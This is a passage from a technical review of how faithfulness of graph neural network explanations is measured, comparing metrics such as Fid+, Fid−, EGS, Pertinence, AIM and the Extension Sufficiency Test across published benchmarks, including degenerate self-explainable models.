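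A low GInX score therefore does not show that an explanation was unfaithful. The findings about Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients show that a GNN could perform the task without the edges these methods selected, but not whether the original GNN relied on those edges.

The pattern of deletions can also reveal a graph's class. If an explainer removes a ring from molecules of one class and scattered edges from the other, the fine-tuned GNN can learn to predict the class from what is missing. Accuracy then stays high even though the deleted edges were important. *F-Fidelity* calls this information leakage and avoids it by using random masks that don't depend on the explainer.

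GInX-Eval also takes a lot of computation. Amara and colleagues compared 12 explainers and three baselines, and nine levels of removal for each would mean 135 rounds of fine-tuning for one model on one dataset. Every explainer has to explain the training graphs as well as the test graphs. GInX-Eval scores an explainer across a whole dataset, so a chemist can't use it to check whether the explanation of one particular molecule is right. The researchers present it as a tool for checking other metrics and annotated explanations, and do not recommend it as a routine metric.

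### Scoring explanations by generalisation

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which uses explanations to train new GNNs and measures how well these handle unfamiliar graphs. The idea is that a label's true causes still predict it when the data change, unlike accidental correlations, so an explainer that finds those causes should help a new GNN generalise.

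They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight. They trained a GNN on one part, collected explanations of its predictions, and trained a new GNN on the same part with an added penalty. The penalty grows when the output is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation, so it pushes the new GNN to rely on the explained nodes. They then tested it on the other three parts against a GNN trained without the penalty:

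$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}}\times 100\%$$

Here $P$ is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. If guidance raises it from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%.

The study covered four datasets, four GNN architectures and eight explainers, and trained 11,200 models. Guidance from the annotated explanations gave a positive EGS in all 32 settings of the main table, which used a GAT, with gains from 0.01% to 10.58%. Other architectures gained less consistently, and a GIN did worse with guidance in two settings on a molecular dataset. On MUTAG, guidance from most explainers also helped, but much less than guidance from the annotations.

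These gains are probably overstated. For each part of the data, Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the three test parts, when an average would have been fairer. If guidance did nothing and each result were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the best of the three would still be positive 87.5% of the time.

The way they processed the explanations also affected the results. They found the connected pattern that appeared most often among an explainer's top-ranked nodes and marked every occurrence of it, rather than using each explanation directly. On TRIANGLE, a synthetic dataset in which triangles determine the class, the most common pattern was often just a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and there were none left to penalize. Many explainers got an EGS of zero for this reason, whatever the quality of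 their original explanations.

Even with better processing, the EGS would measure something different from fidelity. Suppose the original GNN identifies mutagenic molecules by a solvent that is common in the lighter ones. A faithful explainer would mark the solvent. A new GNN guided by this explanation would fail on heavier molecules, so the explainer would get a low EGS even though it described the original model correctly. An explainer that always marked the NO2 group, regardless of the model, could score much higher.

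## Do different scores rank explanations the same way?

Fid+, Fid− and their many variants differ in how they alter the graph and in how they measure the change in the model's output. These differences can affect which explainer ranks highest as well as the size of the scores.

### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues fit the scores into one template with two settings. One setting is a distance $d$ between the model's output on the intact graph $G$ and on an altered graph $G'$. The other is a probability distribution over the altered graphs that the test allows:

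$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(G,G')\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(G,G')\big]$$

Graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep the explanation $R$ and change its complement $C$, while graphs drawn from $p_C$ do the reverse. A good explanation has a Suf near zero and a high Nec.

| Score | Estimates | Distance | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Absolute change in target-class probability | Delete the whole complement |
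| RFid− | Sufficiency | Same | Delete random parts of the complement |
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | KL divergence between class probabilities | Set features outside the explanation to zero |
| Probability of sufficiency | Sufficiency | Whether the prediction stays the same | Scale the complement by the explainer's scores |
| Fid+ | Necessity | Absolute change in target-class probability | Delete the whole explanation |
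| RFid+ | Necessity | Same | Delete random parts of the explanation |
| Probability of necessity | Necessity | Whether the prediction changes | Scale the explanation by the explainer's scores |

For Fid+ and Fid−, the distribution contains a single altered graph, so the average is one difference. The robust versions average over many graphs. The probability of sufficiency counts predictions that stay the same, so it has to be subtracted from 1 to fit the template.

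Azzolin and colleagues convert both quantities so that higher is better, and define faithfulness as their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{2\,S\,N}{S+N}, \qquad S = e^{-\text{Suf}}, \qquad N = 1-e^{-\text{Nec}}$$

Like the characterization score, this is low if either part is low. In their experiments, $d$ is the L1 distance, which sums the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, it is twice the absolute change in the target-class probability.

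For graph 1 in the four-graph example, removing the explanation lowered the target-class probability by 0.55, and keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.10. The L1 distances are 1.10 and 0.20, so $N$ is 0.67, $S$ is 0.82 and Faith is 0.74. If $d$ were the change in target-class probability instead, Faith would be 0.58 for the same three model outputs. Even a perfect explanation would score only 0.93 with the L1 distance and 0.77 with the change in probability, because $N$ cannot reach 1. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a value such as 0.5 does not mean the same thing for different metrics.

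### How far a score can move

Suppose a GNN recognises a five-node cycle from the edges alone, ignoring node features, and an explainer returns five edges outside the cycle. Setting the features outside the explanation to zero does not change the prediction, so the unfaithfulness is 0, the best possible score. Deleting the edges outside the explanation destroys the cycle, so Fid− is 1, the worst possible score.

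Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this. An explanation can have perfect sufficiency on the altered graphs that one test allows and get the worst possible score on another test. This happens if the second test uses only a graph that contains the explanation but gets a completely different prediction. The same is true of necessity if the second test uses only a graph that changes the explanation but leaves the prediction intact. The proof requires only that the first test uses a finite set of graphs, as all the scores in the table do, and that a suitable graph exists outside this set.

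This is a worst case, because the second test is chosen to contradict the first, so it doesn't show how often the scores that researchers use disagree. The worst case matters most when whoever chooses the test has an interest in the result. A bank that has to justify its loan decisions, for example, could pick the changes under which its explanations look faithful. Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who certifies explanations should have to disclose the distance and the allowed changes.

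They recommend strict tests for high-stakes uses. The strictest version allows any change to the complement, including new nodes and edges, and compares all class probabilities. A loose version allows only deletions and checks only the predicted label. An explanation that passes the strict version perfectly also passes the loose one, but this guarantee doesn't extend to imperfect scores.

Rathee and colleagues argued in 2022 that no single measure of faithfulness suits every dataset and type of explanation. They use RDT-fidelity for explanations that include features, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency for explanations made only of nodes or edges. This rule would avoid the misleading score of 0 in the cycle example.

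### The rankings on Motif2

To see whether the choice of perturbation matters in practice, Azzolin and colleagues used two tests to measure the sufficiency of explanations from the self-explainable GNNs LECI, GSAT and CIGA. One test replaced the complement with that of another graph and also removed random edges. The other only deleted a fixed number of random edges from the complement. They ran both tests on ordinary Motif2 test graphs and on out-of-distribution ones, which attach the same motifs to a type of base missing from the training data.

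The table shows normalised sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 100, with the spread over five training runs and the rank in brackets.

| Test graphs | Model | Replace complement | Delete edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | LECI | 81 ± 3 (1) | 82 ± 3 (2) |
| In distribution | GSAT | 78 ± 1 (2) | 84 ± 2 (1) |
| In distribution | CIGA | 65 ± 7 (3) | 73 ± 6 (3) |
| Out of distribution | LECI | 83 ± 6 (2) | 88 ± 6 (1) |
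| Out of distribution | GSAT | 76 ± 2 (3) | 79 ± 3 (3) |
| Out of distribution | CIGA | 85 ± 9 (1) | 86 ± 3 (2) |

LECI and GSAT swap first place on the ordinary graphs, and CIGA falls from first to second on the out-of-distribution graphs. But in both cases the models are only two or three points apart and their spreads overlap or touch, so the swaps could be due to chance.

The same comparison on two other datasets, Motif-Size and CMNIST, gave no swaps. Changing the test therefore altered the ranking in two of the six cases (three datasets, each with two kinds of test graph), both on Motif2.

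The evidence that the scores themselves change is much stronger. All 18 averages were higher when the test only deleted edges, by up to 15 points. This makes sense, because deleting a few edges usually changes a graph less than replacing most of it. On these datasets, the choice of test affected how faithful a model looked more than it affected which model looked best.

CIGA's rise from 65 on ordinary graphs to 85 on out-of-distribution ones is also large, but that comparison changes both the test and the graphs being explained. The experiment also compares three different models, so it doesn't show whether two scores would rank several explanations of the same model differently. Di Mauro and colleagues did find different rankings when they changed how they removed edges.

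### Random explanations of the same size

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random explanation would get. Suppose each graph has 20 edges, only one of which matters, and removing that edge lowers the target-class probability by 0.60. An explainer that finds it in half of the graphs has an average Fid+ of 0.30. This is a good result if each explanation contains two edges, because two random edges would average only 0.06. With ten edges per explanation, it is no better than chance, because ten random edges would also average 0.30.

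The random explanation therefore has to be the same size as the real one. Size also matters in the retention test, since keeping a random 90% of a graph often preserves the prediction.

Early comparisons with random edges gave conflicting results. A 2020 survey by Yuan and colleagues found that most explainers scored better than random edges on fidelity, although DeepLIFT did worse than random on two synthetic datasets. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) found that random edges scored better on unfaithfulness than every explainer it tested, but they did not score best on stability, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

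Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared the explanations of self-explainable GNNs with random subgraphs of equal size. One model, GISST, learns which edges and features to use, with a penalty for using too many. ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN instead compare the input with prototypes, which are typical patterns learned from the training data. The table shows average scores on the 188-molecule version of MUTAG, with the model's explanations first and the random subgraphs second.

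| Model | Unfaithfulness (low is good) | Fid− (low is good) | Fid+ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| PIGNN+P | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |

ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both got a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, because the model's output probabilities hardly changed whichever part of the molecule it received.

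Comparing scores with a random baseline also changes the rankings. On raw scores, ProtGNN ranks first on Fid− and last on Fid+. When methods are ranked by their lead over random subgraphs, it is last on Fid− (0.08) and first on Fid+ (0.14). Neither ranking is reliable, because the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.30. But the change in rank shows how much of a raw score can come from the model rather than the explanation.

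Christiansen and colleagues tested the four models on four datasets but excluded ProtGNN from two of them because it classified the graphs poorly. That left 14 combinations of model and dataset, each compared with random subgraphs on three metrics, for 42 comparisons in total. On the reported averages, the random subgraphs did at least as well as the models' explanations in 15 comparisons: five for unfaithfulness, three for Fid− and seven for Fid+.

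On Fid+, the models' own explanations failed to beat random subgraphs half the time. One possible reason is that Fid+ depends on the model's output for the complement, which a self-explainable GNN never trains on, according to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. Christiansen and colleagues suggest another reason for the prototype models, which is that converting a matched prototype into a subgraph is inexact.

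Random baselines usually select scattered edges, whereas many explainers return connected subgraphs, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect connectedness. Random connected subgraphs of the same size would be a fairer baseline for those explainers.

### A benchmark with two million explanations

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a benchmark whose score includes the random baseline. They compared eight explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs, generating about two million explanations. The ten tasks consisted of predictions about nodes and predictions about edges on each of five datasets.

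The study used two scores related to fidelity. One of them, Effective Compactness, is the number of top-ranked edges a researcher must delete before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. For a classification task, this is the size of the smallest explanation with a label Fid+ of 1, and lower scores are better.

Pertinence compares the explainer's order of deletion with random orders of the same edges:

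$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(C(k) < C_j(k)\big)$$

Here $C(k)$ is the model's output after deleting the explainer's top $k$ edges, $C_j(k)$ is the output after deleting $k$ edges in the $j$-th random order, and $K$ is the Effective Compactness. Both orders delete the same number of edges at each step, so the random baseline always matches the explanation in size. A random ranking would score roughly 0.5, but it can score lower because ties count against the explainer. For example, if $K$ includes every edge, the last step is always a tie.

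The table shows the average Pertinence of the edge rankings.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
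| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Input×Gradient, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. It clearly beat GNNExplainer and GraphMask, two methods designed for graphs, and nearly matched Integrated Gradients, which took roughly 100 times as long on most tasks.

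An edge at full strength has an input of 1, so its Input×Gradient score is just the signed gradient. Saliency usually drops the sign, which would explain much of the gap between the two methods, because signed rankings do better on deletion tests.

The test may also partly explain GNNExplainer's low scores. GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction when kept, whereas Pertinence measures what happens when edges are removed. Pertinence also depends on the exact order of the edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* found that, on simple models, GNNExplainer roughly gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. Such a mask contains little information about order.

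The ranking of explainers changed when Nerini and colleagues scored node features instead of edges. In node classification, GNNExplainer ranked third of eight on features, with a Pertinence of 0.90, but seventh on edges. Deconvolution ranked seventh on features and tied for third on edges. A single faithfulness score for each explainer would not show these differences.

Pertinence and Effective Compactness mostly agreed on the best explainers. This agreement only weakly supports the two scores, because both use the same sequence of deletions. Nerini and colleagues also conclude that their scores are clearly related to existing fidelity metrics, on the grounds that gradient methods did well in earlier benchmarks too. But their main results don't show how closely the rankings agree, because they include neither Fid+ nor Fid−.

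Both scores resemble Fid+ rather than Fid− by construction, since neither tests whether the top edges are sufficient on their own. Pertinence also doesn't measure the size of a drop, so an explainer whose deletions always lower the output by 0.001 more than random deletions gets a perfect score.

The benchmark leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, some of the best-known graph explainers, because they did not meet its selection criteria, which required an open-source licence and support for every type of task. The finding that a simple method matched or beat more complex ones therefore applies only to the explainers in the table.

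### AIM: sampling nodes instead of edges

Most fidelity scores are used to compare explainers on one model. Proszewska and Siddharth wanted to compare explanations from different models. Changes in logits are unreliable for this because each model has its own output scale. Their framework, AIM, has ten scores, two of which measure sufficiency and necessity using only the predicted class.

The sufficiency test keeps the nodes in the explanation and adds each remaining node with a probability of 0.5. The score is the share of the resulting random samples in which the prediction stays the same. The necessity test removes the nodes in the explanation, keeps each remaining node with a probability of 0.5, and measures how often the prediction changes. Higher scores are better on both tests.

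Proszewska and Siddharth sample subgraphs to reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but their test changes far more of the graph than robust fidelity usually does. Their test keeps an edge between two nodes outside the explanation only if it keeps both nodes, which happens 25% of the time. The robust fidelity score RFid− keeps about 90% of those edges at its usual setting.

More seriously, the necessity score can be high even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose a GNN predicts "cycle" only if all five nodes of a cycle are present, and an explainer wrongly selects five nodes outside it. The test removes those five and randomly removes about half of the other nodes. The whole cycle survives with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the prediction changes in about 97% of samples.

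| Explanation | AIM sufficiency | AIM necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The five cycle nodes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five nodes outside the cycle | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| No nodes | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The sufficiency score separates the correct explanation from the useless ones, but the necessity score barely does. Comparing the result with random nodes would reveal the problem, because random nodes would also score at least 0.97.

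In the experiments, the best model depended on which property was measured. ProtGNN did better on sufficiency and necessity than the two graph kernel networks, which compare parts of the input with learned patterns, but its explanations were less stable when the input changed slightly. On MUTAG, its explanations also matched the annotations worst, with an overlap of 0.65 compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for the other four models.

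These scores are also best cases, because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for each experiment to maximise agreement with the annotations or, if there were no annotations, the sum of sufficiency and necessity. Explanations from different models could therefore differ in size.

### Measuring agreement between scores

The most direct way to test whether scores agree is to compute several of them for the same explanations and correlate the rankings. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this on non-graph data.

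*DocXEval* (2026) compared scores for models that interpret documents. Several faithfulness scores, including a sufficiency score, correlated strongly with each other. Another correlated moderately with the rest, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two showed no correlation with the others and were also poor at distinguishing between explainers. So when two scores disagree, the reason may be that one is unreliable rather than that they measure different properties.

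*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposed a score for how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the original model. The score's rank correlation with faithfulness correlation, an established score, was 0.628 over all results but only 0.452 within a single dataset, model and data split. The lower figure is more relevant to choosing an explainer, because people normally choose one for a single model and dataset.

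Pooling results across datasets can hide complete disagreement between two scores. Suppose two scores each rank three explainers on two datasets. Both give every explanation on the first dataset a higher value than any on the second, perhaps because the first dataset's model is easier to explain, but they rank the explainers in opposite orders within each dataset. The pooled Spearman rank correlation is 0.54, although the correlation within each dataset is −1.

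Faithfulness and plausibility scores can disagree. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that, in recent evaluations, several popular explainers were no more faithful than random edge rankings despite a strong AUROC against annotations.

Some scores appear to disagree only because papers name them differently. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) swaps the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, as Zhang and colleagues do, but defines both so that high values are good. A Fidelity− of 0.9 is therefore excellent in that paper but very poor under the usual definition.

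## Can an explanation score well and still say little about the model?

An explanation can be faithful under a strict definition and still reveal nothing about what the GNN learned. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if changing the rest of the graph never alters the model's output (strict sufficiency) and changing the explanation always does (strict necessity). They prove that for one important family of GNNs, each prediction has only one strictly faithful explanation, which does not depend on the model's weights.

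Injective GNNs always give different inputs different internal representations. This is useful because a GNN that gives two graphs the same representation cannot give them different labels. But it also means that every edge and feature in the computation graph affects the output. If an explanation omits one edge of a node's computation graph, deleting that edge changes the class probabilities. Even if the target class's probability only falls from 0.9500 to 0.9499, the explanation is not strictly sufficient.

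A strictly faithful explanation has to include everything within $L$ hops of the target node in node classification, or the entire input in graph classification. If one GNN recognises mutagenic molecules by their NO2 groups and another by their carbon rings, the strictly faithful explanation for both is the whole molecule.

The proof covers tasks with two classes and changes that only remove parts of the graph. If changes can also add nodes and edges, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because a change could always add the pattern that identifies the other class. The proof also requires every change to alter the class probabilities, which distinct internal representations do not guarantee. The earlier model that compares red and blue neighbours does not meet this condition, because deleting one red and one blue edge leaves its output unchanged.

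The result also does not apply to scores based on the predicted label, since a fall from 0.9500 to 0.9499 does not change the predicted class. For an ordinary GNN, it makes more sense to look for a small, reasonably faithful explanation than for a perfect one.

### Why self-explainable GNNs can escape

In a self-explainable GNN, an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph as the explanation and a separate classifier $g$ makes the prediction, so $f(G) = g(e(G))$. If the extractor returns the same subgraph however the complement changes, and the classifier receives only that subgraph, then changes to the complement cannot affect the output and the explanation is strictly sufficient. If the classifier is also injective, every change to the subgraph alters the output, so the explanation is strictly necessary too, and a six-edge motif could be strictly faithful.

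In practice, information about the complement leaks into the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues describe four ways to prevent this:

- The extractor gives everything outside the explanation a score of exactly zero. An edge with a score of 0.05 can still carry a weak message.
- The classifier works from the raw input features. The extractor's own node vectors already contain information from neighbours outside the explanation.
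- The final pooling step includes only the explanation.
- The classifier has no shortcuts between distant nodes, such as an extra node that exchanges messages with all the others.

The popular models examined did not fully meet these conditions, and attempts to fix this had mixed results. Focusing the pooling step on the explanation raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons, although some gains were smaller than the spread between training runs. Forcing scores to be exactly zero helped the RAGE model, whose faithfulness on BBBP rose from 33 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. But it hurt GSAT on Motif2, where accuracy fell from 92% to 53% and faithfulness from 61 to 24. Exact zeros are difficult to combine with gradient-based training.

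A classifier without leaks solves only part of the problem, because the extractor still reads the whole graph. If changing the complement makes the extractor select a different subgraph, the prediction can change too.

### Minimal explanations with zero faithfulness

The training of many self-explainable GNNs rewards explanations that are as small as possible. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that the training objectives of several popular models reach their minimum exactly when the model returns the smallest subgraph that gets the same predicted label as the full graph. The proof assumes perfect accuracy and an extractor that either fully includes or fully excludes each edge.

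A minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and the input has ten. Any single edge is a minimal explanation, and it is perfectly sufficient because keeping it preserves the output. Deleting it leaves nine other edges, so the output is still "yes" and the necessity is zero. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also zero. Only an explanation with all ten edges would have a necessity above zero.

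The zero seems harsh, since one edge is enough to prove that the graph has an edge. It comes from redundant evidence, which Faber and colleagues had already identified as a problem for removal tests. Minimal explanations can also fail to distinguish between models, however they are scored.

A second model answers "yes" only if no node is isolated. Any single edge is a minimal explanation for both models when both answer "yes", and any single node is one when both answer "no". Someone who saw all of these explanations could not tell the models apart, although the models give different answers for a graph with one edge and one isolated node. The second model answers "no" for that graph because of the isolated node, but each of the three nodes is an equally good minimal explanation.

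A prime implicant is a more informative explanation. It preserves the prediction no matter how much of the rest of the graph is present, and no smaller part of it does the same. In a triangle, a prime implicant for "has an edge" is one edge. For "no node is isolated" it is two edges, because with only one, the third node could be present without its edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation is perfectly sufficient if and only if it contains a prime implicant, and that its necessity is above zero only if it overlaps with every prime implicant.

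When a label depends on the presence of a motif, a minimal explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. This supports using self-explainable GNNs for such tasks, although the explanation's necessity would again be zero if the graph contained a second copy of the motif. However, prime implicants can grow with the graph, and finding them can require running the model on every possible subgraph.

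### A label hidden in the explanation

A minimal explanation at least preserves the prediction. Self-explainable GNNs can also return degenerate explanations, which encode the predicted label but are unrelated to how the model computed it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a synthetic dataset called RBGV, after the colours red, blue, green and violet.

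Each graph in RBGV has a random number of red and blue nodes, one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. A graph's label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

A model can still be perfectly accurate while showing only these nodes. Its extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if the comparison gives a negative label and the violet node if it gives a positive one. The classifier reads the colour of the selected node and outputs the matching label. If the classifier receives neither node, it gives both labels a probability of 0.5. A user would see a green node as the explanation of every negative prediction and might conclude that green nodes cause negative labels.

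The table shows how this model responds to a graph with five red and three blue nodes. Its explanation is the green node.

| Input | Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected node | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 5 | 3 | Green | 1 |
| Green node only | 0 | 0 | Green | 1 |
| Green node removed | 5 | 3 | None | 0.5 |
| All edges deleted | 5 | 3 | Green | 1 |
| Three red nodes removed | 2 | 3 | Violet | 0 |

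Keeping only the green node leaves equal numbers of red and blue nodes (zero of each), so the model still predicts "negative" and Fid− is 0, the best possible score. Removing the green node halves the probability, which gives a Fid+ of 0.5, so the explanation also appears necessary. RFid−, which is computed by deleting random edges outside the explanation, is 0 because deleting edges does not change the number of nodes.

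Only the last row shows the problem. The green node is still there, but the prediction has changed because the model depends on nodes that are not in the explanation.

Fid− would do better on positive predictions. A graph with only the violet node also has no red or blue nodes, so the model no longer predicts "positive". Fid− can therefore give the violet node a bad score and the green one a good score, although the two are equally uninformative.

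Necessity tests are unsuitable for this problem even in principle, because the classifier uses the green node. Removing that node affects the output, however little the node has to do with the extractor's decision. A stability test would not help either, because the explanation changes only when the majority colour does. An equally accurate model could swap the two colours and show violet for negative predictions.

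### EST: searching for a change that matters

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which looks for changes like the one in the last row. It considers every subgraph $G'$ of the input $G$ that contains the explanation $R$, and reports the largest change in the output:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\,f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs. A score of 0 means no removal outside the explanation changes the output, so lower is better. Fid− is computed on only one of these subgraphs, the explanation itself.

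There are usually too many subgraphs to try them all, so the researchers sample them at random. In each draw, they keep the explanation, keep each node outside it with probability 0.5, and then keep each remaining edge outside it with probability 0.5.

The sufficiency test of Proszewska and Siddharth samples nodes in the same way as EST but reports how often the prediction stays the same. In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, blue nodes outnumber red ones in only 14% of draws, so the share of preserved predictions would still be 0.86 or higher. EST needs just one draw where blue outnumbers red to reject the explanation, and more than 99.9% of 50-draw samples contain at least one.

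### How often did the tests reject bad explanations?

Most earlier evaluations of faithfulness metrics compared them with human annotations or checked whether they gave worse scores to noisier explanations. Azzolin and colleagues instead trained three kinds of self-explainable GNN (SMGNN, GSAT and DIR) to give unfaithful explanations, and built a benchmark from those explanations. On most datasets, these models were about as accurate as normally trained ones.

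Each test tried up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any change to the complement altered the prediction or left the model highly uncertain. A necessity test rejected an explanation if any change to it left the prediction the same. The table gives the range of rejection rates over the three models, in percent. All the explanations were bad, so a higher rate is better.

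| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replace the complement | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

MNISTsp represents images of handwritten digits as graphs, where each node is a patch of the image. SST2P consists of sentences labeled by sentiment, with one comma and one full stop added to every graph. On RBGV and SST2P, the tests that only delete edges or replace the complement accepted most of the bad explanations. Only EST rejected a substantial share of bad explanations on all four datasets.

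Fid+ did worst on MUTAG, where the bad explanations had an average Fid+ of 0.69 to 0.79, which would normally count as excellent. These explanations consisted of a molecule's carbon atoms or its hydrogen atoms. Removing so much of a molecule is likely to change the prediction whether or not those atoms explain it.

A test that rejected every explanation would get a perfect result in this benchmark, so the researchers also tested good explanations as a control. These came from models whose explanations contained all the relevant information, such as every red node in a graph with a red majority. EST rejected 1% of them on RBGV and 1% to 7% on MNISTsp. The test that replaces the complement rejected 76% to 93% on RBGV and 35% to 86% on MNISTsp, so its apparent success with the bad explanations on MNISTsp is partly due to rejecting too many explanations in general.

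The control did not include MUTAG, where nobody knows exactly which features a model needs, so EST might also reject many good explanations of molecules. Its rejection rate of 94% to 97% on MUTAG is therefore weaker evidence than its results on RBGV and MNISTsp.

The comparison also favours EST in one respect, because it allowed 50 chances to detect a problem, while Fid− and Fid+ allowed one each. The settings for RFid− are also unclear, because the paper describes removing each outside edge with probability 0.9, whereas the original default keeps about 90% of them. Removing so many edges could have raised the rejection rates for RFid− on MNISTsp and MUTAG, but it does not explain the failure on RBGV, where the label does not depend on edges.

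Bad explanations can also look right to people. In a further experiment, the researchers added coloured patches to the digit images, with a different colour for each digit, and trained models to show only the digit and its surroundings as the explanation. The models were almost perfectly accurate, but when the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. The models relied heavily on the colours, which their explanations did not show. RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's. EST rejected 51% and 54%, and Fid− did nearly as well, with 51% and 45%.

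### Degenerate explanations from ordinary training

Similar explanations also appeared when Azzolin and colleagues trained the models with their normal objectives. The table shows average results for eight combinations of model and dataset and describes typical explanations from the runs that the researchers examined.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid− (%) | Rejected by RFid− (%) | Typical explanation |
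|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100 | 59 | 12 | 6 | One red or one blue node |
| RBGV, DIR | 98 | 70 | 28 | 30 | The violet node or one blue node |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 99 | 87 | 54 | 78 | The green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 87 | 99.5 | 69 | 96 | Background patches |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 95 | 2 | 1 | 5 | The digit and some background |
| SST2P, DIR | 83 | 50 | 38 | 14 | Punctuation and words such as "of" |
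| SST2P, SMGNN | 83 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Emotional words |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The whole sentence |

The averages hide some runs in which Fid− failed completely. In one run on RBGV, DIR explained negative predictions with the violet node and positive ones with roughly a single blue node. Fid− rejected none of these explanations, while EST rejected 47%. In one run, SMGNN marked both the green and the violet node for negative predictions and nothing for positive ones. Fid− again rejected none of the explanations for negative predictions, while EST rejected 99%.

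GSAT's explanations on RBGV are less obviously wrong. A red node for a red majority looks sensible, and it is a minimal explanation, but it doesn't show that the model has to compare all the red and blue nodes. Because a subgraph is an awkward way to explain a count, the 2025 work on minimal explanations paired a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear rule. In a similar red-and-blue task, the combined model learned to use only the rule. Azzolin and colleagues report that its accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% when they switched off the subgraph part, but fell to 50% when they switched off the rule.

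"Ordinary training" needs qualification because the researchers chose settings that favoured small explanations. For DIR on RBGV, they reduced the share of the graph that it could keep from 50% to 1%. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, so the model had learned to pass the label through a tiny subgraph. The researchers had also added irrelevant nodes to every graph in RBGV and SST2P. The background patches in MNISTsp are more natural, so SMGNN's explanations there are better evidence that the problem can arise outside purpose-built datasets.

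The training objectives help explain why degenerate explanations arise. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for several popular models, encoding the label in irrelevant subgraphs can give a training loss at least as low as showing the true explanation, provided that the irrelevant subgraphs are no larger. This makes degenerate explanations possible, but training does not always produce them. For example, GSAT found the digits on MNISTsp, and SMGNN found emotional words on SST2P.

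### The limits of EST

EST may reject good explanations because the altered graphs are unlike those the model was trained on. The changes are heavy. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation is kept only if the draw keeps both nodes and then the edge, which happens 12.5% of the time. Taking the maximum makes the problem worse because a single unreliable output can determine the score. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. That is reasonable for an audit, but a high EST does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

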